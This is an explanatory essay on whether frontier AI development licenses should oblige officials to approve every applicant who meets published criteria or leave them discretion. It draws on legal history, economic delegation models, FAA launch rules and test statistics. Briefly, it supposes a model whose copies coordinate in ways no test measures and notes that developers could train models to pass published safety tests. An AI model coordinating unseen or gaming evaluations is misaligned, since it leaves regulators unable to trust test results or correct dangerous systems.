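# Rule-Based and Discretionary Criteria for AI Development Licenses

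## What makes a license shall-issue or discretionary?

An AI development license is government permission that a company must get before it builds or releases certain AI systems. The best-known proposals apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A legislature that creates such a license also determines, deliberately or not, how much discretion officials have. Under a shall-issue license, officials must grant the license to every applicant who meets the published criteria. Under a discretionary license, also called may-issue, officials may use their own judgment to refuse an applicant who meets the criteria.

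The term "shall-issue" comes from American firearm permits. In a shall-issue state, the statute requires the sheriff or police to give a concealed-handgun permit to anyone who meets listed conditions, typically a minimum age, a safety course and a clean criminal record. In a may-issue state, the same official could refuse someone who met all the conditions, often for lacking a good enough reason to carry a gun. The Supreme Court cut back that power in its 2022 *Bruen* ruling. The distinction depends on whether the statute uses "shall" or "may", so it applies to any other license.

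### Licenses and their neighbors

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, defines licensing as authorization for an activity that the law otherwise forbids. Bills on AI often combine licensing with weaker tools, which don't require a developer to wait for approval. A disclosure duty makes a developer publish facts about its system or hand them over. Registration puts a developer or a model on a government list, which the paper compares to checking a box, so that officials can monitor it and respond when something goes wrong. An audit examines a developer or a system against a set of criteria and produces a finding, which doesn't by itself permit or forbid anything.

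The labels in a statute are a poor guide to whether it requires registration or licensing. Guha and colleagues point out that American pesticide "registration" works as a license because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it. Some bills would require both, as New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A8195* would for "high-risk" advanced AI systems.

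Governments license mainly to hold a minimum standard of quality or to ration something scarce, according to Guha and colleagues. A duty to grant a license to every qualified applicant fits only the first purpose. If there is room for five radio stations and nine applicants qualify, officials must reject four, whatever the criteria. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler drew on his experience as chair of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. He wrote that spectrum licenses enriched the companies that held them and shut out everyone else, and he expected an AI license to do the same. He also objected that AI algorithms, unlike airwaves, are not scarce, since people can run freely available models without anyone's permission. But this lack of scarcity also weakens his analogy, because a shall-issue AI license would not cap the number of holders.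 The cost of meeting the criteria could still keep small companies out.

### What an AI license could cover

Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages that could each require a license: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a particular model there, and then another license to offer the model to customers. A legislature could also require a single license for all three stages, or a license only at release that depends on how the company trained the model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) uses nearly the same division, into hardware, creation and dissemination.

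A license can also attach to the company instead of to one of its activities. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the individual model is a poor target for regulation because much of a system's capability now comes from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it. They added that rules based on a model's characteristics quickly become outdated, and gave the example of a compute threshold, which triggers legal requirements based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

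What a license covers limits its criteria. An inspector can check a data center for guards, locks and secure hardware. A license for a training run comes before there is a model to test, so its criteria have to concern the developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that developers at this stage show adequate protection against theft, keep registers of safety incidents and assess the risks before the run begins. Officials can't rely on tests of the model itself until release, and those tests are immature. Smith notes that even leading developers have discovered safety problems and new abilities after deployment.

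### Precision and the duty to grant

How strict a license's requirements are and how much discretion officials have in granting it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Guha and colleagues combine them by arranging licenses along a single line. At one end are occupational and firearm licenses, which require courses, exams and background checks, and at the other are export and sanctions licenses, which officials decide case by case. Most licenses do fall somewhere on that line.

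Licenses differ in how precise their criteria are and in whether officials must approve an applicant who meets them. A rule is a requirement whose content is fixed before anyone applies, such as a numerical test score. A standard is a requirement in general words, such as "reasonably safe", whose meaning officials decide case by case. Either type of requirement can be paired with a duty to approve qualified applicants or with discretion to refuse them, which gives four combinations.

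| | Officials must approve a qualifying applicant | Officials may refuse a qualifying applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise criteria (rules)** | Shall-issue handgun permit: minimum age, safety course, no felony conviction | May-issue handgun permit: the same fixed conditions, after which the police may still refuse |
| **General words (standards)** | US approval of a new drug: officials must approve unless a ground listed in the statute applies, such as inadequate proof of safety | Export or sanctions license: officials weigh the facts of each case |

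A license is shall-issue if officials must grant it to anyone who meets the requirements, and discretionary if they may refuse it anyway. A long and exact list of requirements does not guarantee a license to an applicant who meets them all, because a single sentence elsewhere in the statute may let officials refuse. Even where officials have a duty to grant, one vague requirement on an otherwise exact list can give them most of the freedom they would have under a discretionary license. Many licenses mix the two sorts of criteria. A law graduate, for example, must pass an exam, which is a rule, and must also satisfy the examiners of her character and fitness, which is a standard.

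A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. Tern, a small AI company, wants to release a model that has passed every published test of whether it would help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. During a demonstration, an official notices that copies of the model coordinate in a way that no test measures. Tern also competes with a large company whose founder is a friend of the minister.

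If the statute reads "shall approve if the tests are passed", Tern gets its license, and neither the worried official nor the minister's friend can hold it up. People can dispute only whether the testers ran the tests properly. If the official was right to worry, the government has made a false approval, meaning it has licensed a system that is too dangerous. It then has to change the tests to prevent another false approval, and it needs some other legal power to stop Tern.

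Under "shall approve if reasonably safe", the official can count the coordination against Tern, but she must base any refusal on safety. Once she concludes that the model is reasonably safe, she must approve it. Friendship with the minister is not a safety ground, but it can still quietly affect the review if she examines Tern's model for six months and the rival's for six days.

Under a rule that says she "may approve if in the national interest," the official can decide on almost any grounds. She could refuse because of the coordination, because the rival employs more people, or because Tern's founder has criticized the government. Even if she finds that the release would serve the national interest, the word "may" lets her refuse. Her decision might be a false refusal, the denial of a license to a system that is in fact safe enough, but Tern would struggle to show this because safety was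 only one of the things she could consider.

The shall-issue wording also has a gap. "Shall approve if the tests are passed" requires officials to approve everyone who passes, but it does not forbid them to approve someone who fails. If the rival's model failed, officials could still grant it a waiver. Favoritism means treating equally qualified applicants differently because of ties, payments or politics, and a waiver for the rival that Tern could never have got would be as clear a case of it as a groundless refusal. To close the gap, the statute must also bar officials from licensing anyone who fails.

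### The proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing frontier AI reached a wide public on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Wheeler quotes him asking Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could revoke the license and would ensure compliance with safety standards. His proposal covered who would need a license and how a company might lose one, but not whether a company that complied would have a right to one. Microsoft endorsed licensing soon afterwards. According to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), the company's blueprint acknowledged that defining a highly capable model would be one of the first difficulties, which also concerns who must apply.

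Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework for an AI law. It proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies deploying sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes the framework as making the license "conditioned on" programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. Under that wording, a company would need these programs to get a license, but having them would not guarantee one. The oversight body could have treated the programs as a complete checklist or as the start of a wider inquiry, and the quoted conditions don't favor either reading.

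Anderljung and colleagues came closest to a duty to grant. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would have had to apply for licenses. They proposed that a deployment license "would be granted and sustained" if the developer demonstrated compliance with a specified set of safety standards. This is shall-issue on its face, but they acknowledged that the content of those standards was still undefined. The starting set they offered consists of general duties, such as thorough risk assessment and scrutiny by outside experts, and an official could reject almost any risk assessment as not thorough enough. They wanted the criteria to become more rule-based over time, and one of their goals for future safety tests was to rely as little as possible on an evaluator's judgment or discretion. Their proposal therefore starts in the lower left of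 the table and is meant to move to the upper left.

Drafts that describe the licensing procedure in more detail differ in how much discretion they give the regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligent AI, proposed a regulator with wide powers, but approval would be automatic for applications with no significant capability upgrade. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote a model bill that would require permits for AI systems of "high concern". *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi's section-by-section review of that bill, describes its permit process as a holistic judgment guided by rubrics, with no fixed set of requirements. A licensing bill before the New York State Senate would give the state's Department of State "discretion to issue or refuse to issue any license", but would also require the department to follow the provisions for each license. A court could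 read that requirement as a limit on the discretion or as a formality.

### India's permission rule of March 2024

India briefly had a permission requirement with no criteria. On March 1, 2024, a few weeks before a general election, its IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in the country. *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing 'unreliable' AI tools* (Kalra and Vengattil, 2024) reported that the advisory came a week after a minister had attacked Google over its Gemini chatbot's answer to a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

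The advisory did not define "under-tested" or "unreliable". Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, found that neither word had a settled scientific meaning and that the text cited no law giving the ministry power to demand prior approval. Nachiappan (2024) wrote in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that it was also unclear how an application would proceed. Startups protested that only giant companies could afford the testing and approvals. On March 4 the deputy IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied in a personal social media post that the rule applied only to "significant platforms" and not to startups. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory. According to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, the new version dropped the permission requirement and instead asked for labels on unreliable output.

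The rule lasted only two weeks, so it offers little evidence of how officials would have used the power. It is better evidence of how companies react to such a rule. They could not tell whether they needed permission or how to get it, and the smaller ones assumed they would lose. American developers faced similar uncertainty in 2026. In June, Dean Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody knew the requirements for what he regarded as a de facto federal license. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* that the government's framework was still unpublished in October.

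### Two tests for any design

In June 2026, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory third-party testing and a licensing power that would let the government block models that present unacceptable risks. Amodei runs Anthropic, a developer that any such law would cover. He would confine the power to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three, and he wanted protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A narrower power is harder to abuse but more likely to leave out the next danger.

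One test of a license is therefore how well it resists favoritism and influence from incumbents, the companies already established in the market. Tern and its well-connected rival should get the same answer on the same evidence. A rule that the regulator must license every applicant who meets precise criteria protects Tern when it applies, but incumbents may already have influenced the criteria. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator favors the interests of the companies it regulates, can happen both when criteria are written and when applications are decided. Anderljung and colleagues warned that capture becomes more likely when officials know less than the industry, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when officials are expert. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. When Axios asked Blumenthal in 2023 how smaller developers would manage, he said there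 was a way but did not describe it.

The other way to judge a license is by how it handles new risks. When a danger appears that nobody had written a test for, as with Tern's coordinating copies, the license has to give someone the authority to act on it in time. Authority alone is not enough, because officials can miss the danger and approve the system, or see a danger where none exists and keep a safe system off the market.

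## When do fixed rules beat official judgment in theory?

The economic argument about rules and standards starts with what each costs to write and apply. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver listed four things that change when a regulator makes a requirement more precise. He adapted the list loosely from Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). The first is the cost of writing the requirement, including gathering information and agreeing on where to draw the line. The second is the cost of applying it, for both officials and applicants. The third is how many people comply, and the fourth is how often the requirement covers cases it shouldn't or leaves out cases it should cover.

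Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. A regulator could ground every pilot at 60, or ground anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. Anyone can apply the age limit quickly, but it grounds healthy pilots and may leave some unfit younger ones flying. The risk standard is closer to what the regulator wants, but pilots, airlines and doctors would disagree about its meaning, often leading to a hearing. The regulator could also publish tables that combine age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours. These would be objective and perhaps accurate, but hard to use.

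*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains the difference in cost between rules and standards by when the research behind a requirement is done. It treats the requirement's complexity as a separate matter. Rules usually cost more to create because the research is done in advance, while standards cost more to apply because it is repeated in each case. Rules are therefore cheaper overall when similar cases recur.

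Whether a rule or a standard costs less depends on the number of applications, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rule that sets precise tests for AI models costs $20 million to write and $0.1 million per application to run, while a "reasonably safe" standard costs $2 million to write and $1 million per application. After n applications, the rule has cost 20 + 0.1n million dollars and the standard 2 + n million. They break even at 20 applications, when each has cost $22 million. At five applications, the standard is cheaper, at $7 million against $20.5 million, and at 100, the rule is cheaper, at $30 million against $102 million.

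### Few applicants and fast change

Whether a rule costs less than a standard depends on how many applications it can handle before someone has to rewrite it. If eight companies apply each year and the tests stay useful for three years, the rule costs $22.4 million and the standard costs $26 million. If the tests go out of date every year and each new version costs another $20 million, the rule costs $62.4 million over the same three years. On these costs alone, detailed rules are therefore a poor fit for a field with few applicants and fast change.

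Frontier AI looks like such a field, but the number of applications depends on what needs a license. If ten companies each needed approval for four model updates a year, the number of applications would reach the break-even point in six months. Licensing the companies themselves might produce ten applications in several years.

Diver expected licensing criteria to be vaguer than ordinary prohibitions because licensing decisions are often few and important, and because officials have to predict the effects of something complicated, such as a new competitor entering a market. He expected more precise criteria for driver's and occupational licenses, where officials make many decisions that each matter little to society.

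Two of Diver's case studies show the contrast. In the 1970s the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who charters national banks, received about 120 formal applications a year and judged them on broad factors such as management and community need. Diver thought this reasonable because the process was cheap and centralized, and because a bank's prospects depended on too many things for a simple test. The Immigration and Naturalization Service received 90,450 applications in fiscal year 1977 from visitors seeking permanent residence. It proposed a list of favorable and adverse factors in 1979, then withdrew it in 1981 because it thought nobody could foresee every factor that might matter. Diver rejected this defense. Dozens of offices were deciding these cases, and the agency eventually reversed more than 90% of the denials that applicants appealed.

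Officials can make a standard more like a rule over time by explaining their decisions, so that later applicants can see what earlier ones had to show. But the Comptrollers gave little or no explanation for their charter decisions, and almost no precedent developed. In 1980 the staff of the Senate Banking Committee complained that the vague criteria had exposed the process to charges of favoritism. Adding up the costs of writing and applying criteria leaves out favoritism, because an official can understand a case perfectly well and still decide it to benefit a friend.

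### Bias against variance

Economists study this problem with a model of delegation that Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. In the model, a principal hands a decision to an agent who knows more about each case but wants a somewhat different outcome. The principal can't pay the agent for good decisions and can only limit which decisions the agent may make. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) describes this situation as common in regulation and politics as well as inside firms. For an AI license, the principal is the legislature and the agent is the licensing official.

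Suppose an official decides how strict to be with an applicant, on a scale from 0 (a short form) to 1 (the most demanding tests and conditions available). Each case has a right level of strictness, θ, which the official can see but the legislature can't. The official has a bias b, so she aims for θ + b. The loss from a decision is the square of its distance from θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

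The best fixed rule sets strictness at the average of θ. Its average loss is the variance, σ², which measures how widely cases spread around that average. Under full discretion, every decision misses θ by exactly b, so the loss is b². Discretion therefore beats the rule only when b is smaller than σ.

In licensing, b stands for regulatory capture. A positive b could mean that officials are too strict because they want to protect an incumbent from newcomers. Officials who are too close to the applicants would be too lenient, which would make b negative, and the calculation would be the same with the signs reversed. The variance stands for novelty, meaning differences between cases that legislators couldn't provide for, such as the coordinating copies of Tern's model. It excludes differences they can foresee, because they can write those into the rule, for example by requiring harder tests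 for models with strong hacking skills.

Suppose θ is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The variance is then 1/12, or about 0.083, and σ is about 0.29. Full discretion is better than the rule with a bias of 0.2, where it loses 0.040, but much worse with a bias of 0.4, where it loses 0.160.

The legislature can also take a middle option and let the official choose freely up to a cap. The best cap in this example is 1 − b. According to Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, the principal should set the cap at the decision it would make if it knew only that the case was serious enough for the agent to reach the cap. With a bias of 0.2, the official reaches a cap of 0.8 whenever θ is 0.6 or more. In those cases θ averages 0.8, so the cap is right on average for them.

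The loss under the cap has two parts:

- When θ is below 1 − 2b, the official gets what she wants and the loss is b². These cases are a share 1 − 2b of the total, so they contribute b²(1 − 2b).
- When θ is above 1 − 2b, she chooses the cap. The gap between θ and the cap then runs evenly from −b to b, and integrating its square over that range gives (2/3)b³.

The total is b² − 2b³ + (2/3)b³, or b² − (4/3)b³, for b up to 1/2. At b = 1/2, the cap is also 1/2 and the official reaches it in every case, so the outcome is the same as under the fixed rule.

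| Bias (b) | Fixed rule | Full discretion | Discretion with a cap at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Capped discretion does better than both alternatives until the bias reaches 1/2. In licensing, the cap would be a statutory limit on what officials may demand from an applicant.

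The advantage of a cap doesn't depend on the even spread of cases assumed here. Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational delegation* (2007) found that for small biases a cap is best for any smooth distribution of cases, though the best level for the cap depends on the distribution. Their *Optimal delegation* (2008) gave conditions under which the agent should choose freely within a single range, and showed that these hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. The answer can change if the agent's bias varies a lot from case to case. Ball and Gao note that Melumad and Shibano found it best to offer just two options when the bias is sensitive enough to the facts.

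### Officials who can't see the danger

The model assumes that the official knows θ. If she can observe only part of what matters, her remaining uncertainty adds to the loss. Suppose her tests and inspections can explain half of θ's variance of 1/12. The other half, about 0.042, remains as error. With a bias of 0.2, full discretion then has a loss of 0.082, barely below the fixed rule's 0.083. Novelty therefore favors discretion only to the extent that officials can recognize new dangers.

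The pilot rule is a real example of this problem. At Congress's request, a panel of the National Institutes of Health examined a wide range of medical and performance tests for older pilots. It found none that predicted loss of function accurately enough to replace the age limit, though it acknowledged that no medical evidence supported 60 in particular. The crude rule survived because examiners had no better way to judge individual pilots, and an AI regulator with immature tests could be in the same position.

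How much an official knows also depends on how much freedom she has. In Ball and Gao's version of the model, the agent must work to learn about the case, so an agent with little control over the decision has little reason to investigate. A regulator that must approve every applicant who passes a fixed list of tests would similarly have less reason to look for dangers outside the list.

Ball and Gao found that when the agent's bias is small, the principal should combine a cap with a gap around the decision the agent would make without investigating. For a license, this might mean forbidding the standard set of conditions an official would impose on a model she hadn't studied. She would have to choose something clearly lighter or clearly heavier, and would be worse off if she guessed wrong. But the law would sometimes rule out the decision that both she and the legislature prefer. Semenov studied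 a biased agent who may or may not be informed, and also found gaps in the best set of choices when the bias is small or medium. These results are hard to turn into a workable statute, but they show that fixing the list of permitted decisions affects how much officials find out.

### Catastrophic errors

Squared loss penalizes a decision that is too lenient by 0.2 as much as one that is too strict by 0.2. Few people would accept that for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Diver thought regulators should prefer flexible or intricate requirements when classification errors are especially serious. But whether flexibility helps depends on whether officials tend to be too lenient or too strict.

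Suppose an error of leniency causes 100 times the loss of an equal error of strictness, and the rest of the example stays the same. The best fixed rule rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, and its average loss is about 0.28. Under full discretion, an official who is too strict by 0.2 still causes a loss of only 0.04. An official who is too lenient by 0.2 causes a loss of 4.0, more than 14 times the average loss from the fixed rule.

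The limits on discretion also have to change. For the strict official, the best cap rises from 0.8 to 0.98, so the legislature should let her demand nearly anything. For the lenient official, no range of choices is better than the fixed rule of 0.91. If catastrophe is the main concern, the law should let officials ask for more than the criteria require but not let them accept less.

The factor of 100 is an assumption, and the result depends on it. Refusing a safe system can also lose important benefits, such as a faster search for a drug. Someone who values those benefits more highly would choose a smaller factor and a tighter cap on what officials may demand.

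### Favoritism and changes of government

The model treats capture as a bias that is the same for every applicant, whereas favoritism varies between applicants. Suppose an official is too strict with Tern by 0.2 and too lenient with its well-connected rival by 0.2. Her average bias is zero, but her average loss under the original squared loss is still 0.040. A cap of 0.8 restrains her only when she deals with Tern, and a floor of 0.2 restrains her only when she deals with the rival. Using both reduces the average loss to 0.029.

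Even then, most of the favoritism can remain. If the right strictness for both companies is 0.5, Tern gets 0.7 and the rival gets 0.3, both within the limits. A fixed rule would treat the two alike. A legislature that values equal treatment for its own sake therefore has a reason to prefer fixed rules beyond their effect on average loss.

Bias can also change when a new government takes office. If officials have no bias under one government and a bias of 0.5 under the next, and each governs half the time, the average loss under discretion is 0.125, compared with 0.083 under the rule. Discretion does worse even though the average bias, 0.25, is below σ, because squaring gives large errors more weight. A legislature should therefore judge a discretionary license partly by the worst government likely to use it.

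Bank chartering illustrates how much decisions can vary under vague criteria. Diver reports that the Comptroller approved 18% of applications in 1965, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Economic conditions and official policy toward competition changed over those years, so the differences alone don't show bias. Still, an applicant would have had trouble predicting the outcome from the published factors.

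Several economists have asked how to limit an official whose leanings nobody knows in advance. Laussel and Long (2019) found that a constitution should set both a floor and a cap on a future politician's choices. The range between them should be wider when the facts the politician will face are more uncertain, which suggests wide limits for a fast-moving technology. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (2018) shows that a principal who is sufficiently averse to large errors should set the same cap for every agent instead of offering them different terms.

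Such limits work only if the government keeps to them. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet modeled two political factions that take turns in power. They found that narrow mandates for the executive are credible when its bias comes from time inconsistency (the temptation to abandon a policy that seemed right when it was announced), but not when officials have different preferences from the people they represent. A minister who wants to help a friend's company is closer to the second situation, so someone outside the ministry would need to enforce a cap on his discretion.

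### Criteria that companies help to write

So far the legislature has set the rule at the average of θ, so the rule has been unbiased. If a company persuades the drafters to move it by d, the loss under the rule becomes σ² + d². If d is 0.2 in the original example, the loss rises from 0.083 to 0.123, about the same as under full discretion with a bias of 0.35.

If incumbents can push the criteria exactly as far as they can push officials, then d equals b and full discretion always does better, because b² is smaller than σ² + b². The argument that rules protect against capture therefore depends on companies having more influence over individual decisions than over criteria written in advance. This is plausible where drafting is public and rivals can object, but less so where only the largest developers understand the tests well enough to help write them.

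Incumbents may also prefer to have no clear criteria. Diver argued that vague or complicated licensing standards can keep competitors out by making applications expensive and uncertain. His example was American television. The Federal Communications Commission had kept its standards vague for thirty years, and the networks opposed clearer criteria for entry. Only 17 contested hearings between rival applicants took place from 1961 through 1978. Diver inferred the networks' motive from what they stood to gain, so this evidence is only suggestive.

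### Principles first, rules later

The fullest application of these ideas to frontier AI is *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses "principle" for what this literature calls a standard, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure. A rule might require testing for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol. Schuett and colleagues see the two as ends of a spectrum, and for each requirement they ask what the maximum level of detail should be and who should specify it. They do this for nine safety practices, including model evaluations, information sharing and security controls.

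They advise beginning mostly with principles, although some requirements could already be rules. Regulators and third parties should watch closely how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up regulators' capacity. The approach should probably become more rule-based over time. A legislature could follow this advice with either a shall-issue or a discretionary license, since the advice concerns only how precise the requirements are.

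Schuett and colleagues base the recommendation on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
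- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

If some of these are wrong, they write, an approach with more rules might be better.

In the delegation model, poorly understood and changing risks mean high variance, which favors judgment. Limited expertise reduces what judgment can achieve, so principles have to come with close oversight and more capacity. None of the seven assumptions is about bias among officials, though bias matters as much as variance to the model's result. A government that expects political pressure on its regulator could therefore accept all seven and still want more rules at the start.

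Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's 2025 warning about outdated rules supports the assumption that the risks change quickly. Ball's 2026 complaint about the unknown requirements of the de facto federal license casts doubt on the assumption that developers cope well with uncertainty. How well they cope depends on their size. A large developer can pay lawyers and testers until an unclear requirement becomes clear, while a small one may run out of money first.

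## How would a shall-issue AI license work?

The closest working model for a shall-issue AI license is the American license to launch a rocket. A launch can kill bystanders, and the technology changes quickly. One company, SpaceX, conducts about five of every six US launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). Even so, Congress requires officials to approve any applicant who complies with the law.

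The duty to issue a license is in section 50905 of Title 51 of the US Code, which GovInfo's *License applications and requirements* reproduces. Within 180 days of accepting an application, the Secretary of Transportation "shall issue" a license after deciding in writing that the applicant complies, and will continue to comply, with the statute and its regulations. In practice, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes this decision. The decision must also be consistent with safety and with the country's national security and foreign policy interests, so officials can still refuse a license on two grounds that can't be reduced to a numerical test.

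European Union law has a more general duty in Article 10 of the 2006 Services Directive, which covers permits for many ordinary businesses, such as builders and hotels, but not for transport, finance or healthcare. The criteria for a permit must be clear, objective, proportionate and public in advance. Authorities must grant the permit as soon as an appropriate examination shows that the applicant meets the conditions. If they refuse, they must give full reasons, and the applicant can challenge the refusal in court or before another appeal body. A legislature could copy this wording into an AI law almost unchanged, but the launch rules show more clearly what happens at each step.

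### Publishing the criteria

Published criteria take away the official's power to decide how much risk is acceptable. The FAA's launch rules, in Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, do this with numbers. eCFR's *Safety Requirements* lists these limits for each launch:

| Who is at risk | Limit |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1-in-1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
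| Workers at neighboring sites, as a group | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one of those workers | 1-in-100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |

Expected casualties are the number of people an accident would hurt multiplied by its probability, added up over all possible accidents. A 1-in-20,000 chance of an accident that hurts two people would use up the whole limit for the public. An official who thinks this limit is too generous can't refuse a launch for that reason.

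The limits apply to each launch separately, so total risk grows with the number of launches. Shepardson (2026), in *US FAA looks to streamline rules for commercial space launches*, reported 178 launches in 2025 and a White House goal of at least 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. If every flight were exactly at the limit, 178 flights would cause an average of 0.018 casualties a year and 1,000 would cause 0.1. If each AI model were licensed separately, total risk would likewise grow with the number of models. Officials could not refuse the fiftieth model because of the combined effects of the first forty-nine, unless the criteria covered those effects.

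The FAA still has some discretion, because its numerical limits on risk to the public cover only debris, toxic releases and blast waves, and it judges any other hazard case by case. The rules, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, also require the FAA to approve the applicant's methods for five things, including the flight safety analysis, before it accepts an application. An applicant may replace many of the requirements, but not the main casualty limits, with an alternative if it "clearly and convincingly" demonstrates equal safety. This flexibility is most useful to companies with enough engineers to make the case.

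Part 450 sets many of the results an operator must achieve and lets the operator propose how to demonstrate them. The FAA chose this approach after problems with two earlier sets of rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA's older rules for single-use rockets were so detailed that many became obsolete. Its older rules for reusable rockets were flexible, but the agency found them too general to be clear.

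Even a numerical rule can be ambiguous. One FAA launch safety provision limits expected casualties to 0.01 if a rocket goes off course. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reported that some applicants thought this required two calculations, one for flights that the operator aborts and one for flights that stray, while others counted only one. FAA guidance didn't end the confusion, and in November 2026 the agency proposed wording that would require a single averaged figure.

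Developers could train a model to do well on any test that an AI regulator published in full. The regulator could instead publish the type of task, the number of trials and the pass mark, and keep the individual tasks secret. But someone would then have to choose the secret tasks, and applicants couldn't check whether a rival got easier ones. Drawing each applicant's tasks at random from one sealed collection would reduce the risk of favoritism, though it wouldn't settle who should write the criteria.

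### Checking that an application is complete

The FAA can still delay launch applications considerably, even though a completeness check is supposed to stop officials from holding up an application by saying that something is missing. An applicant must consult the FAA before applying, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this time doesn't count toward the 180 days. The 180 days start only when the FAA accepts the application as complete enough to review.

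Even after the FAA accepts an application, it can ask for any other information it needs to determine that safety, national security and foreign policy interests are protected, under eCFR's *License Application Procedures*. If it can't continue because of missing information "or for any other reason", it pauses the review period until the applicant resolves the issue. Ground Based Space Matters' *For Whom the Clock Starts, For Whom it Stops, and Tolling* (2017) explains that the FAA can accept incomplete applications because it has this power.

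Suppose Tern, the small AI company with the well-connected rival, applied under similar rules. Officials could ask for its training records in March, more test results in June and a new security plan in September. Each request might be reasonable on its own. Tern would never receive a refusal it could appeal, and it might run out of money while the deadline for a decision was paused.

Congress set tighter rules for licensing private satellites that photograph the Earth. That law, also on GovInfo, requires officials to publish a complete and specific list of the information an applicant must provide. Applicants are held to the list in force when they first apply. If officials don't point out missing information within 30 days, they can't later refuse the license because of it.

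An AI law could adopt this check, but a strict version would prevent an official who noticed something strange in a model on day 40 from asking about it. The law could allow later requests if the official named the criterion each one concerned and a more senior official signed each request. It could also cap the total time the clock may be stopped.

### Running the tests

With testing, the official no longer makes the largest judgment, which is whether the model is safe enough. Under an illustrative criterion, which no regulator uses, a model passes if, in 60 independent trials, it completes no dangerous task, such as breaking into a protected computer network.

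If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it passes by completing none of the 60 tasks is (1 − p)⁶⁰. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so a pass supports, with 95% confidence, a true rate below about 5%. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 0.99⁶⁰ chance of passing, or about 55%. If 1% is safe enough, about 45% of the decisions on such models would be false refusals.

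Changing the number of trials and the number of successes allowed changes both errors:

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance that a 5% model passes | Chance that a 1% model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.6% | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 24% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 4% |
| 299 | 0 | Below 0.001% | 95% |

The first three versions give nearly the same protection against a model that completes the dangerous task 5% of the time, but the third almost never refuses a model with a 1% rate. The third also needs three times as many trials and requires officials to approve a model even if they have just watched it complete a dangerous task four times. Passing the last version is evidence that a model's true rate is below 1%, but this version would refuse most models with a rate of 1%. Statistics can describe these options, but choosing between them means deciding how many safe models to refuse to stop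 a dangerous one.

The right limit also depends on how the public will use the model. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a person who can make 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. A rate that is tolerable for a model with strict limits on use could be far too high for one that anybody can run as often as they like.

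Rules on retesting matter as much as the number of trials. If a company may apply ten times with the same 5% model, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.046)¹⁰, or about 38%. Forbidding retests would permanently deny licenses to many safe models. Allowing one retest cuts the failure rate for a 1% model from 45% to about 21%, but raises the 5% model's chance of approval to about 9%. The regulator could instead allow ten attempts with 103 trials each, which would bring the 5% model's overall chance of approval back to about 5%. The regulator would also have to decide when a revised model counts as a new one, since a developer could make a trivial change to get more attempts.

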